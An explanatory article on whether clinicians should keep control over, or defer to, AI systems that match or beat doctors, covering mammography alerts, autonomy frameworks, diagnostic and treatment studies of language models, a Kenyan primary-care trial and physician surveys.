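# Clinician Autonomy and Deference When AI Outperforms Doctors

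## What does it mean for a clinician to keep control or to defer?

Professional autonomy in healthcare is the freedom of doctors, nurses and other clinicians to decide how they diagnose, treat and organise their work, within the standards of their profession. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now match or beat doctors on many tests of diagnosis and treatment planning, and some are already used in routine care. When a clinician and a system disagree about a patient, somebody has to decide which answer to follow. Medical evidence, the psychology of people who supervise machines, medical ethics, employment relations and negligence law are all relevant to that decision.

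Germany's breast cancer screening programme provides a well-documented example of such a disagreement. Two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). If either finds something suspicious, both meet at least one head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe an AI system that radiologists at 12 screening sites could choose to use within this routine. The radiologist reads the images first. If she reports them as normal but the software rates them as highly suspicious, it shows an alert, marks the suspicious region, and prompts her to look again and accept or reject the alert.

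### Three meanings of control

Suppose software flags a mammogram as suspicious, and the radiologist looks again and still sees a normal breast. Saying that she is in control could mean that people trust her judgement over the software's output, that she has the authority to decide, or that she is accountable for the result. All three were usually true of the same person, so people who talk about "keeping the doctor in control" rarely distinguish between them.

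The disagreement is first about what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives others a reason to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them a reason to act, and uses a doctor's diagnosis as its example of the theoretical kind. Writers on medical AI usually speak of epistemic authority, which a source has when others have reason to adopt its judgement on a subject. Radiologists used to have this authority on mammograms more or less by default, and their only rivals were other radiologists. Two radiologists who disagree can explain their reasoning to each other and find out who missed something. When a doctor disagrees with an algorithm, according to the systematic review *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, it is unclear how much weight the algorithm's suggestion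 should carry, and the doctor cannot get an adequate justification from it. A language model will produce a fluent justification on request, but *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues, 2026) cautions that such explanations may be false and generally do not reflect how the system reached its answer.

The German rules give the radiologist less authority than they seem to, because her final say covers only her own reading. She may reject the alert, but the case still goes to the conference if her colleague finds the images suspicious. If she accepts the alert, the conference must still agree before the woman is recalled.

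Answering for the result means having to justify it afterwards to the patient, an employer, a professional regulator or a court. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, says in *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* that doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. Any developer, employer or doctor who created, tested or updated the technology stays responsible for that part of the work. The Medical Council of New Zealand likewise holds doctors responsible for all their clinical decisions and actions in its *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care*.

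If the German rules were changed so that the hospital sent every alert to the conference, the radiologist might still believe the scan was normal, and her colleagues might agree, but she would no longer decide whether to refer it. If the hospital instead left the decision with her, but over the years she came to trust the software more than her own eyes on faint lesions, she would still decide but would give her own judgement less weight. If the patient then had a needless biopsy, the GMC's formula would fit easily enough where the radiologist had accepted the alert herself, but badly where the hospital had required the referral, because it is hard to say which decision was the radiologist's.

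### Seven things a doctor can control

Professionals can keep or lose control over more than diagnosis. Salvatore, Numerato and Fattore (2018), in *Physicians’ professional autonomy and their organizational identification with their hospital*, define professional autonomy broadly as the legitimate control that members of an occupation exercise over the organisation and terms of their work. Schulz and Harrison (1986), writing about doctors in West Germany, Great Britain and the United States, gave a more detailed account that divided physician autonomy into seven components. Grosser, Düvel and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*, applied these components to medical AI, a field where few studies address autonomy directly.

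| Component | Limits that do not depend on AI | How AI could touch it |
|---|---|---|
| **Social and economic** | | |
| Choice of specialty and practice location | Market, bureaucratic and educational restrictions | Hospitals hire fewer radiologists because software reads routine scans |
| Control over earnings | Fee schedules, reimbursement rates, salaried status | An insurer cuts the fee for reading scans that software has already sorted |
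| Control over the nature and volume of tasks | Hierarchical management, contracts, scarce shared resources | A manager raises the number of scans per shift because software marks the easy ones |
| **Clinical** | | |
| Acceptance of patients | Rules that assign patients by geography, specialty or insurance | A triage system determines which patients reach which doctor |
| Control over diagnosis and treatment | Budgets, limits on tests and prescriptions, protocols, gatekeeping | An alert contradicts the doctor's reading of a scan |
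| Control over the evaluation of care | Peer review, audit, comparisons of outcomes | Software searches old records for diagnoses the doctor missed |
| Control over other professionals | Limits on managing other health staff directly | A nurse takes from software the advice that a doctor used to give |

The last column mixes possibilities that Grosser and colleagues discuss, such as gatekeeping and retrospective audit, with invented ones, such as the fee cut.

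Most public argument is about control over diagnosis, but a doctor can keep that control and still lose it in other parts of her work. For example, the radiologist's hospital might guarantee her right to reject any alert. Her manager might then add 20 examinations to each session, reasoning that the software has already picked out the plainly normal ones. The department might also log every alert she rejects and bring the list to her annual review. Although nobody would have overruled any of her readings, she would have lost what Salvatore and colleagues describe as the ability "not to be managed in the industrial sense", along with some control over how others judge her work. These losses would also affect her diagnoses, because she would have less time for a second look and a reason to avoid rejecting alerts.

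Salvatore and colleagues add a component that the seven leave out, doctors' influence on organisational decisions in their unit and hospital. For AI, this may matter as much as anything in the table, because somebody has to choose which system to buy and whether its use is compulsory. Grosser and colleagues (2026) raise the opposite worry, that doctors may not regard earnings or choice of specialty as part of their autonomy.

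Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, distinguish the medical profession's freedom to set its own standards from the individual doctor's freedom to judge what a patient needs. A medical society that writes a guideline telling its members to follow a validated algorithm is using the profession's freedom to narrow the individual's. Funer and Wiesing do not think this is automatically a loss. In their view, individual doctors have discretion because it helps patients, so the case for that discretion weakens wherever something else helps patients more. Doctors do not share a patient's right to make arbitrary choices about the patient's own body.

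### Deferring, overriding and staying in the loop

A clinician defers when she adopts the AI's answer in place of her own because she believes the AI is more reliable. Deference differs from persuasion and compliance. A radiologist who looks at the region the AI marked and now sees the lesion has been persuaded by the evidence. If she still sees nothing but accepts the alert because the software is usually right, she has deferred. If she thinks the alert is wrong but accepts it because hospital policy requires it or because she fears a lawsuit, she has complied without deferring. The log shows an accepted alert in all three cases, so a count of accepted alerts cannot by itself measure deference. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (Kerasidou and Kerasidou, 2025) discusses a stricter notion from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, on which recognising an authority commits a person to dismissing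 any contrary belief of her own. Other philosophers find that too demanding.

An override is a decision contrary to the AI's output. The German software also tags examinations as "normal" when it rates them as highly unsuspicious, so a radiologist can override it either by rejecting an alert or by finding something suspicious in images tagged "normal".

Decision support software makes recommendations and leaves the decision to a clinician, whereas autonomous AI carries out a clinical task without a clinician approving each decision. The same program can do either job. In the German programme, the "normal" tag is decision support because radiologists still read the tagged images. Eisemann and colleagues also modelled an arrangement in which the tag was final and no radiologist read the images, which would be autonomous AI. Kerasidou and Kerasidou cite a skin cancer detection system that can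 also run autonomously and has been approved by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments and devices for the health service.

Whether US law treats decision support software as a medical device depends partly on how much the clinician is meant to rely on it. A 2016 statute excludes some of this software from the definition of a medical device, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, one condition is that the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation rather than rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The exemption is therefore written for a clinician who does not simply defer, though a tired clinician at the end of a shift may still do so.

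A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve the AI's output before it takes effect. How much power that person has depends a good deal on what happens if she does nothing. The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes a scheme for describing AI in billing codes, the *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, and an earlier version of it divides autonomous AI into three levels:

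- At Level I the AI draws conclusions and offers options, and a clinician has to act before anything happens.
- At Level II the AI initiates the diagnosis or management options, with an alert and an opportunity to override. A clinician may still need to act to implement them.
- At Level III the AI initiates management, and it goes ahead unless a clinician takes the initiative to contest it.

The panel responsible for the codes has since approved revisions that clarify the definitions and keep the core structure, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The AMA classifies a Level I system as "autonomous" because the software reaches its conclusion alone, though there is still a human in the loop. The clinician can object at every level, but at Level III she first has to notice that there is something to object to, and a busy clinician may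 not.

Researchers usually compare three arms to find the best arrangement: the clinician alone, the AI alone, and a hybrid in which a clinician decides with AI advice. If the hybrid outperforms both of the others, they call this complementarity. If the hybrid beats the clinician but loses to the AI, the clinician's involvement reduces accuracy compared with using the AI alone.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig et al., 2022) compared an unaided radiologist, a standalone AI and a combination of the two. The unaided radiologist was a single reader, before any consensus conference, which is a less demanding comparison than the screening programme as a whole. In the combination, the AI settled the examinations it could confidently class as normal and passed the rest to the radiologist without showing its classification. The study also evaluated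 adding an alert for the most suspicious images. This arrangement is closer to splitting the work than to giving advice. The study simulated it from decisions that radiologists had already made without AI, so no radiologist had to react to an alert.

### The limits that came before AI

Doctors' autonomy was already limited before AI arrived. In 1986, Schulz and Harrison listed budgets, protocols, audits and fee schedules among the limits. Mechanic (1985) argued in *Physicians and Patients in Transition* that any serious threat to physician autonomy was more likely to come from third-party payers, such as insurers, and new forms of practice, such as for-profit hospitals, than from patients, most of whom Mechanic still considered pliant.

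Many of these limits don't forbid any particular treatment. Salvatore and colleagues mention preset budgets, gatekeepers for certain treatments, and systems that identify doctors with atypical treatment patterns. Under a budget, a doctor may order any scan until the money runs out. If her employer tracks outliers, she may treat each patient as she thinks best but has to explain her overall pattern if it is atypical. AI makes closer tracking possible, since an employer could compare each decision, as the doctor makes it, with a recommendation.

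Following guidelines can be good medicine and still reduce a clinician's freedom. Grosser and colleagues encountered this tension in their 2025 review. One study they covered treated better adherence to guidelines as a benefit of AI for doctors, while on Schulz and Harrison's account strict adherence may reduce control over diagnosis and treatment. Both views seem right, because autonomy in this sense means discretion, and more discretion does not always lead to better care.

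The move from owning a practice to being an employee has probably changed the position of American doctors most. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* (Takahashi and colleagues, 2025) notes that doctors who owned their practices could decide for themselves whether a new technology was worth adopting. Most US physicians have since become employees of hospitals or other corporate systems, and have had to use the electronic systems that came with the job. The paper, an opinion piece, warns that AI may move key decisions further towards people who give more weight to economic or political factors.

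### Who can compel, and who can refuse

Clinicians' main power is to override the AI's advice. Funer and Wiesing argue that a doctor may not ignore a tool that demonstrably serves patients better, but may, and sometimes must, depart from its advice when she has reasons to think it wrong for a particular patient. They add that doctors may lack this freedom in practice, because recommendations could turn into "quasi-commands" without solid legal safeguards, and a shortage of staff may leave no time for a proper review. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, asks in its *Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and its application in healthcare* for staff and patients to be able to opt out of AI decisions or dispute them.

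Employers buy the software, write the protocols around it, set the schedules and run the audits. Insurers can decline to pay, though they cannot examine a patient or sign a report. Patients can refuse a test or treatment no matter who recommends it. Their say over the use of AI is less settled. The New Zealand council expects doctors to obtain informed consent to its use in certain situations, and the GMC wants doctors to discuss the technology, its uncertainties and the alternatives with the patient.

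Developers' design choices shape every disagreement between clinicians and software, even though developers give clinicians no orders. The German alert appears only when the software rates images as highly suspicious. If developers lowered that threshold, the alert would challenge the radiologist more often, and a different display might show her the reasons for the alert as well as a marked region. Developers can also withhold information. Takahashi and colleagues note that the details of the data behind large language models are proprietary.

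Different regulators oversee different parts of AI use in medicine. The FDA and the UK's medicines and devices agency regulate products. The GMC sets the standards that doctors must meet but does not approve technologies. In England the Care Quality Commission, which inspects general practices, expects their use of AI to meet regulatory requirements and good clinical governance, according to its *GP mythbuster 109*. These bodies leave a good deal unresolved. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a report on the website of the UK's Professional Standards Authority, asks how far professionals can or should rely on, question or entirely ignore an AI recommendation. It finds that UK guidance for people who use AI in health and social care is limited and covers only a few disciplines.

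## On which medical tasks does AI now outperform doctors?

How much clinicians should rely on AI depends partly on which is more often right, and that varies by task. The evidence for AI is strongest on diagnosis from written information, where language models have beaten doctors in most of the recent comparisons. There is less evidence on tests and treatments, and very little on whether patients end up healthier. Nearly all of these studies used models that have since been replaced, so current models would probably score higher in the same comparisons.

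### Taking a history

Google built AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a system based on a language model, to hold medical conversations. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann et al., 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors at interviewing trained actors, who played patients in 159 scenarios. Each actor went through the scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, without knowing which was which. Specialist physicians then graded the consultations, also without knowing which were AMIE's.

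The specialists much preferred AMIE's interviews to the doctors'. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that 97% of AMIE's ratings were favourable for drawing out the patient's complaint, compared with 50% of the doctors'. The figures were 88% and 35% for reviewing symptoms across the body, and 85% and 50% for the medical history.

Tu and colleagues concluded that AMIE and the doctors were roughly equal at collecting information from patients, but that AMIE was better at interpreting it. When they gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' interviews, its diagnoses were about as accurate as the ones it reached from its own interviews, and both sets were more accurate than the doctors' diagnoses. AMIE also wrote longer and more structured messages, which may have impressed the graders. The doctors had only two practice sessions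 with a chat format they don't normally use, and they couldn't hear or see the patient. In a separate simulation, AMIE's diagnoses got worse when the patient had poor English.

### Diagnosis

In the same consultations, AMIE's first diagnosis was right 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the doctors, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine* that tabulates eight such studies. At the time, AMIE ran on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. Tu and colleagues point out that most assessment in primary care consists of ruling disease out, but only ten of the 159 scenarios mainly described patients with no worrying new illness.

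The gap is far wider on hard cases. Medical Economics reports that o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists (specialists in internal medicine) did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. The subset size and number of doctors match an earlier study in the *Nature Medicine* table, which used case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If these are the same cases, the patients were real, but their cases were later written up as puzzles with enough clues to solve them. A score of 16% on such cases does not mean that an internist misdiagnoses 84% of her clinic patients.

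*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of tidied-up cases by using the unedited records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two attending (senior) physicians and o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, each listed possible diagnoses from the text available at three points in the patient's stay. Two other attending physicians graded the lists and said they couldn't tell whether a person or a model had written most of them. The table gives the share of patients for whom the list included the exact diagnosis or something very close.

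| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Among the 76 patients, o1 led the better doctor by nine patients at triage and two at admission. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. Two doctors are a small sample, and the graders gave matching scores only 54% of the time. Still, this is good evidence that the models' diagnostic ability carries over from written exercises to messy records.

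In this experiment, the doctors and o1 gave second opinions on paper. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objected to a press release's phrase "emergency room decisions" because nobody in the study was managing a patient. Brodeur and colleagues accept this. Emergency staff often care less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs treatment first and where to send each patient.

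The title of the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), made a bolder claim than the title of the published version. Some of the results don't fit the word "superhuman" well. On six written cases that had never been public, o1-preview (an earlier version of o1) had a median score of 97%, against 74% for doctors with ordinary reference sources, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In another set of written cases, the model did not list a significantly larger share of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses (dangerous ones that a doctor must consider at triage) than senior or junior doctors did.

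*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) also tested AMIE with real patients. A newer version, built on Gemini 2.5, interviewed people by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. For the 98 patients who completed both the interview and the appointment, internists compared AMIE's list of diagnoses with that of the patient's clinician, a doctor or nurse practitioner, without knowing the source of either. They found no significant difference in quality. AMIE's top diagnosis matched the final one in 56% of cases, and its full list included the final diagnosis in 90%.

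The comparison was uneven in both directions. The clinicians could order tests and examine patients at in-person visits. They had also received AMIE's transcript, including its diagnoses, although in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported having had no chance to read it. No test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so the "correct" answer for those patients was a clinician's judgement. The study therefore supports something like parity on routine complaints, far short of the fourfold gap on the published puzzles.

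### Choosing tests

Written cases usually include the test results, but in practice a clinician has to decide which tests to order, and each one costs money. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that includes these decisions. The doctor or the AI asks questions and orders tests step by step, and the benchmark adds up the estimated cost.

Doctors with a median of 12 years' experience diagnosed 20% of cases correctly, at an average cost of $2,963 per case. The o3 model on its own diagnosed 78.6% correctly, at an average of $7,850. Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, software that directs a language model's work, diagnosed 79.9% correctly for $2,397, less than a third of o3's cost. A more expensive setting raised the orchestrator's accuracy to 85.5% at $7,184.

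The doctors scored 20% on 56 difficult cases, but they worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, according to Medical Economics. Hardly any doctor would handle such a case that way, since looking things up is part of the job. The comparison does show that the software can draw on more knowledge than a doctor working alone can remember. It is unclear how much of the gap would remain if the doctors could use reference books and call a specialist.

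*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026) tested an agent called MIRA, which used the 2024 models GPT-4o and o1-preview, inside a sealed copy of an electronic health record. MIRA could choose among more than 85,000 options across eleven tools, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. The *Nature Medicine* table compares MIRA with ten physicians on 311 past cases. MIRA made the right diagnosis in 87.8% of cases, compared with 78.1% for the physicians, and requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for the physicians. The researchers generated the simulated patients' answers from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, so the answers may have been tidier than those a sick person would give on arrival.

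At the Boston clinic, however, the blinded internists judged the clinicians' plans for tests, treatment and follow-up to be significantly more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. They saw no significant difference in the plans' appropriateness or safety. Clinicians who work there know which tests are easy to get and which complaints usually clear up in a week, while AMIE had only the information in the chat.

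### Recommending treatment and managing chronic disease

The widest gap on treatment was in another experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, which used five written cases with questions about what to do next. o1-preview earned a median of 89% of the available points, compared with 34% for doctors who could search the internet and use reference works such as UpToDate. A panel of 25 experts had developed the cases and scoring for an earlier trial. The doctors' scores came from that trial, and two physicians marked the model's answers for the new paper.

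allenlimd's letter about the study, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that this 55-point gap "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority". The doubt is reasonable, because a marking scheme that gives points for each sensible step favours whoever writes the longest list, and a doctor with limited time may write down only what she would do first. Five cases is also a very small sample.

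Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer and much larger test in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*. AMIE, now running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 21 primary care doctors managed patients played by actors in 100 three-visit scenarios. Both could consult the same 627 clinical guideline documents, and specialists in the relevant field graded the plans blind. For the first visit, the specialists judged 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate overall, compared with 74% of the doctors'. (The version published in *Nature* in 2026 has 95% and 72%, according to the *Nature Medicine* table.) The difference was no longer significant at the second and third visits. AMIE's treatment recommendations were more precise at all three visits, and at the third, 91% of them were precise enough, compared with 70% of the doctors'.

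The design suited AMIE in one respect, because the reference treatment plans were drawn from the guidelines, and AMIE retrieves and cites guidelines as it composes a plan. Its better alignment with guidelines is a real advantage where the guideline fits the patient. It is weaker evidence about AMIE's performance with patients whose other illnesses or wishes make the standard treatment a poor choice, although some scenarios included several diseases at once.

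Three chats a couple of days apart are also weak evidence of how well AI would manage a chronic illness over years. The best evidence on that comes from a 2023 randomised trial described by Medical Economics. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted the dose in the usual way. The trial involved real patients and measured an outcome that matters to them directly, but insulin adjustment is unusually well suited to software because it involves one drug and frequent blood sugar readings to guide the dose.

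Average scores can also hide dangerous mistakes. The *Nature Medicine* comment cites a benchmark called NOHARM, which tested 31 language models on 100 real requests for specialist advice. Their recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's score on medical knowledge tests predicted its safety only moderately well.

### Reading images

Software that reads medical images is older than the chatbots. Tu and colleagues note that, in tests on past images, it has matched or beaten doctors on narrow tasks such as spotting one specific finding. Radiologists read every examination in the German mammography programme described earlier, so its results cannot show whether AI alone reads scans better than a radiologist.

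The best comparison for language models comes from a version of AMIE that accepts images. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), patient-actors could upload images during a text consultation, including skin photographs, heart tracings (ECGs) and clinical documents. The *Nature Medicine* table reports that AMIE, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, had the right diagnosis among its first three in 80% of consultations, against 68% for 19 primary care doctors. That score covers the whole consultation, so it doesn't measure image reading alone. Dermatologists or cardiologists would also be harder to outperform than primary care doctors. Brodeur and colleagues cite studies suggesting that general-purpose models reason less well over images and sound than over text. The case that language models outperform specialists is therefore weaker for images than for written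 diagnosis.

### Do better answers make patients healthier?

A trial in Kenya came closest to testing this. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), studied 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the study one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

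Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, saw the patients. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The tool, which ran on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, automatically produced advice on diagnosis and treatment from what the officer typed into the patient's record. Officers could accept, change or ignore the advice. The trial compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working alone, so it cannot show how the AI would have done by itself.

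The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the consultations and found better records in the AI group. The odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports that an earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits to Penda clinics found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI.

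The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged from a set of possible bad events. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 AI patients and 401 controls, while another contributed 90 AI patients and 585 controls.

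Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use for fever, in unnecessary use of malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

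Several explanations fit these results. Experts examined 1,000 of the outputs behind the tool's most serious warnings and rated about 92% safe and appropriate, but clinical officers followed only 19.5% completely. Penda's clinics already audited their care, which left less to improve. Treatment failed for only about one patient in 50 even without AI, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rarer events such as hospitalisation and death. The tool may also have mostly improved the notes.

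In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji draws on the trial to call for direct comparisons of patient outcomes before anyone replaces clinicians with AI. He recalls that people who work on healthcare quality distinguish structures (such as staff and equipment), processes (what clinicians do) and outcomes (what happens to patients). For decades, hospitals measured processes that seemed to go with good outcomes and raised their scores on them. Some of those measures turned out to have little to do with patients' health, and others missed things such as trust and unintended harm. Most studies in which AI beats doctors also measure a process, such as naming the diagnosis or following a guideline, and often use simulated patients.

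The argument is sound, but the Kenyan trial supports it less firmly than Ranji suggests. Ranji writes that AI "did not affect" treatment failure, but the trial only failed to detect an effect and did not rule out a worthwhile one. Process is also linked more closely to outcome in some cases than in others. A correct diagnosis of pancreatic cancer probably matters more to the patient than a fuller note about a cold.

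Eric Topol, a cardiologist, makes a related objection to a 2026 *JAMA* essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, which predicts that AI alone will outperform doctors. Topol commented that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies the essay cites weren't based on real-world medicine. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel replied that few studies use real clinical situations because rules for regulation, liability and payment are not in place. No one has settled who is responsible for an autonomous system's mistakes or who pays for its work. Emanuel also wants better data on how often doctors misdiagnose, because without them nobody knows what error rate AI has to beat.

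Emanuel's reply explains why the evidence is missing but doesn't supply it. The rules do allow some live research. The Boston team was able to use AMIE with real patients by having a physician watch every chat, ready to intervene, and Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger study as the next step. The rules mainly obstruct the trial arm that would answer Topol, in which the AI decides without a clinician's approval.

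### Where doctors still match or beat AI

Medical Economics mentions a small number of studies since 2024 in which unaided doctors matched or beat AI, including on paroxysmal atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes) and on cases with atypical features. The *Nature Medicine* comment warns that a model with near-perfect scores on multiple-choice exams may still do poorly on tests of how well it revises its conclusions when given new, conflicting information. That skill matters a great deal on a ward, where results arrive over several days.

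Adam Rodman, a senior author of both Boston studies, told Narang in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that models are very good with information that a physician has already gathered or that they collect by talking to the patient. He considers them poor at the other work needed before a case can be written down, which includes examining the patient, noticing hesitation in a voice, searching the records and phoning other people. MIRA's results suggest that models may soon become good at searching the records. Doctors will probably keep their advantage for longer in physical examination, and in surgery, delivering babies and colonoscopy, which current robots cannot perform on their own.

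It is therefore fair to say that AI outperforms doctors at one kind of task, diagnosis from text. Given the same text, a good language model is more likely than a typical generalist to list the right diagnosis, especially when the case is obscure or the information is sparse. On management plans, the models have done at least as well as primary care doctors in simulation, and about as well with real patients except on cost and practicality. The clearest evidence that patients do better when software takes over a decision from their doctor is the insulin trial, which concerns only the dose of one drug.

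## What do clinicians and trainees expect to happen to their judgement?

Most doctors in the available studies expect AI to advise them while they keep the final decision. They worry that they will come to rely on it and stop thinking for themselves, or that managers and insurers will start expecting them to follow it. Few fear that it will openly overrule them. The evidence for these views is limited, and researchers have hardly ever asked doctors what they would want if AI were right more often than doctors are.

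### The interviews so far

Grosser and colleagues' 2025 review searched two databases for interviews, focus groups and other qualitative research on AI and physician autonomy. They screened 369 studies and kept seven. Only one, Lombi and Rossero's study of 12 Italian radiologists, explicitly focused on autonomy. It was also the only one to recruit people specifically because they had worked with medical AI. In the other six, participants reacted to descriptions or videos of systems they might use one day. Only one team reported collecting data after 2021, so almost none of these doctors can have had ChatGPT in mind.

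The participants' hopes and fears mostly came in pairs:

| Area | Hopes | Fears |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Software takes over routine tasks and leaves time for complex cases or research | Entering data, fixing errors and training staff use up the time saved |
| Decisions | A second opinion makes doctors more certain and suggests new options | Doctors lose some of their freedom to decide |
| Skills | Up-to-date information makes doctors more expert, especially novices | Doctors rely on the software too much and lose expertise |
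| Status | Radiologists gain prestige by mastering the technology | Doctors in general lose prestige, and radiologists lose authority to other clinicians |
| Patients | Patients welcome care that draws on more evidence | Patients lose faith in doctors who depend on software |

Legal consequences were the one area where participants saw only risks, such as liability for disagreeing with the AI. Some participants worried less about their autonomy if using the AI was voluntary, or if its output was one consideration among many.

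The review doesn't measure how common any of these views is. It counts the studies in which a theme came up, so only a handful of people may have expressed a fear that appears in five of seven studies.

In the summer of 2024, Grosser's group then interviewed seven hospital doctors in Germany who had used KINBIOTICS, an AI system that helps to choose antibiotics for patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Most expected no loss of clinical autonomy. All seven expected AI to save time, and all thought it should not replace doctors in making clinical decisions.

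Interviewees differed on how disagreeing with the AI would affect them. One said it "would definitely influence me" because it would create uncertainty. Another did not expect to be swayed, saying "The experiences and values I have, no AI system can reach." Some expected that if AI cut costs, hospitals and insurers would have a reason to press doctors to follow it. One imagined that insurers "would likely advocate for listening to AI".

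Seven doctors from two hospitals are too few to generalise from, and the interviews were mainly meant to test the questions for a larger study. The interviewees also kept switching between the antibiotic system they knew and other systems they imagined, so even this study's findings are partly about hypothetical AI.

### Surveys that set the doctor against the machine

Surveys reach far more people, but the results depend heavily on the wording. The largest recent one here comes from Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, who surveyed 2,708 doctors at 76 hospitals across China between May and September 2025. One question made the doctors choose which of two things mattered more to them:

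- "A medical AI system is efficacious in delivering what it promises"
- "A medical AI system does not affect my autonomy as a physician"

Doctors chose autonomy in 65.8% of the answers. Zhang and colleagues infer that these doctors prefer "conditional" AI, which fills in a prescription for the doctor to accept, change or veto, to AI that prescribes on its own. The answers are weak support for that inference, because neither option mentions either arrangement. The first option also doesn't specify that the AI prescribes better than the doctor. Software can perform as promised and still be worse than the person using it, so a doctor who assumes that she prescribes at least as well as the software gives up nothing by choosing autonomy. The second option is vague too, since an AI system could "affect my autonomy" by showing an irritating reminder or by sending prescriptions straight to the pharmacy.

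The same doctors were keen on the technology. 78% expected to be ready to use drug-prescribing AI within five years, and only 1.7% could not name a suitable setting in which to start. When they ranked five technical qualities of such a system, proven efficacy and convenience were almost level at the top, well ahead of explainability. They seem to want software that works and to stay in charge of it, which is less dramatic than the forced choice suggests.

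The sample is large but not representative. Hospital administrators invited the participants, and three quarters of the doctors worked at top-tier hospitals. Zhang and colleagues also got no usable answers from 23% of the people who started the survey, and they suspect this group was less enthusiastic about AI.

An older German survey comes closer to describing a real disagreement. McLennan, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, surveyed 844 students who had just started medical school in Munich in October 2019. The survey asked them to suppose that a physician and "a well-tested and accurate AI algorithm" disagreed about a treatment decision. Of the students, 82.5% supported following the physician's judgement, 8.4% supported following the algorithm's, and 30.5% supported letting the patient choose between the two.

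These figures add up to more than 100% because the students rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale. They did not have to choose between the physician and the algorithm, but those who most favoured the physician also tended to reject the algorithm most firmly.

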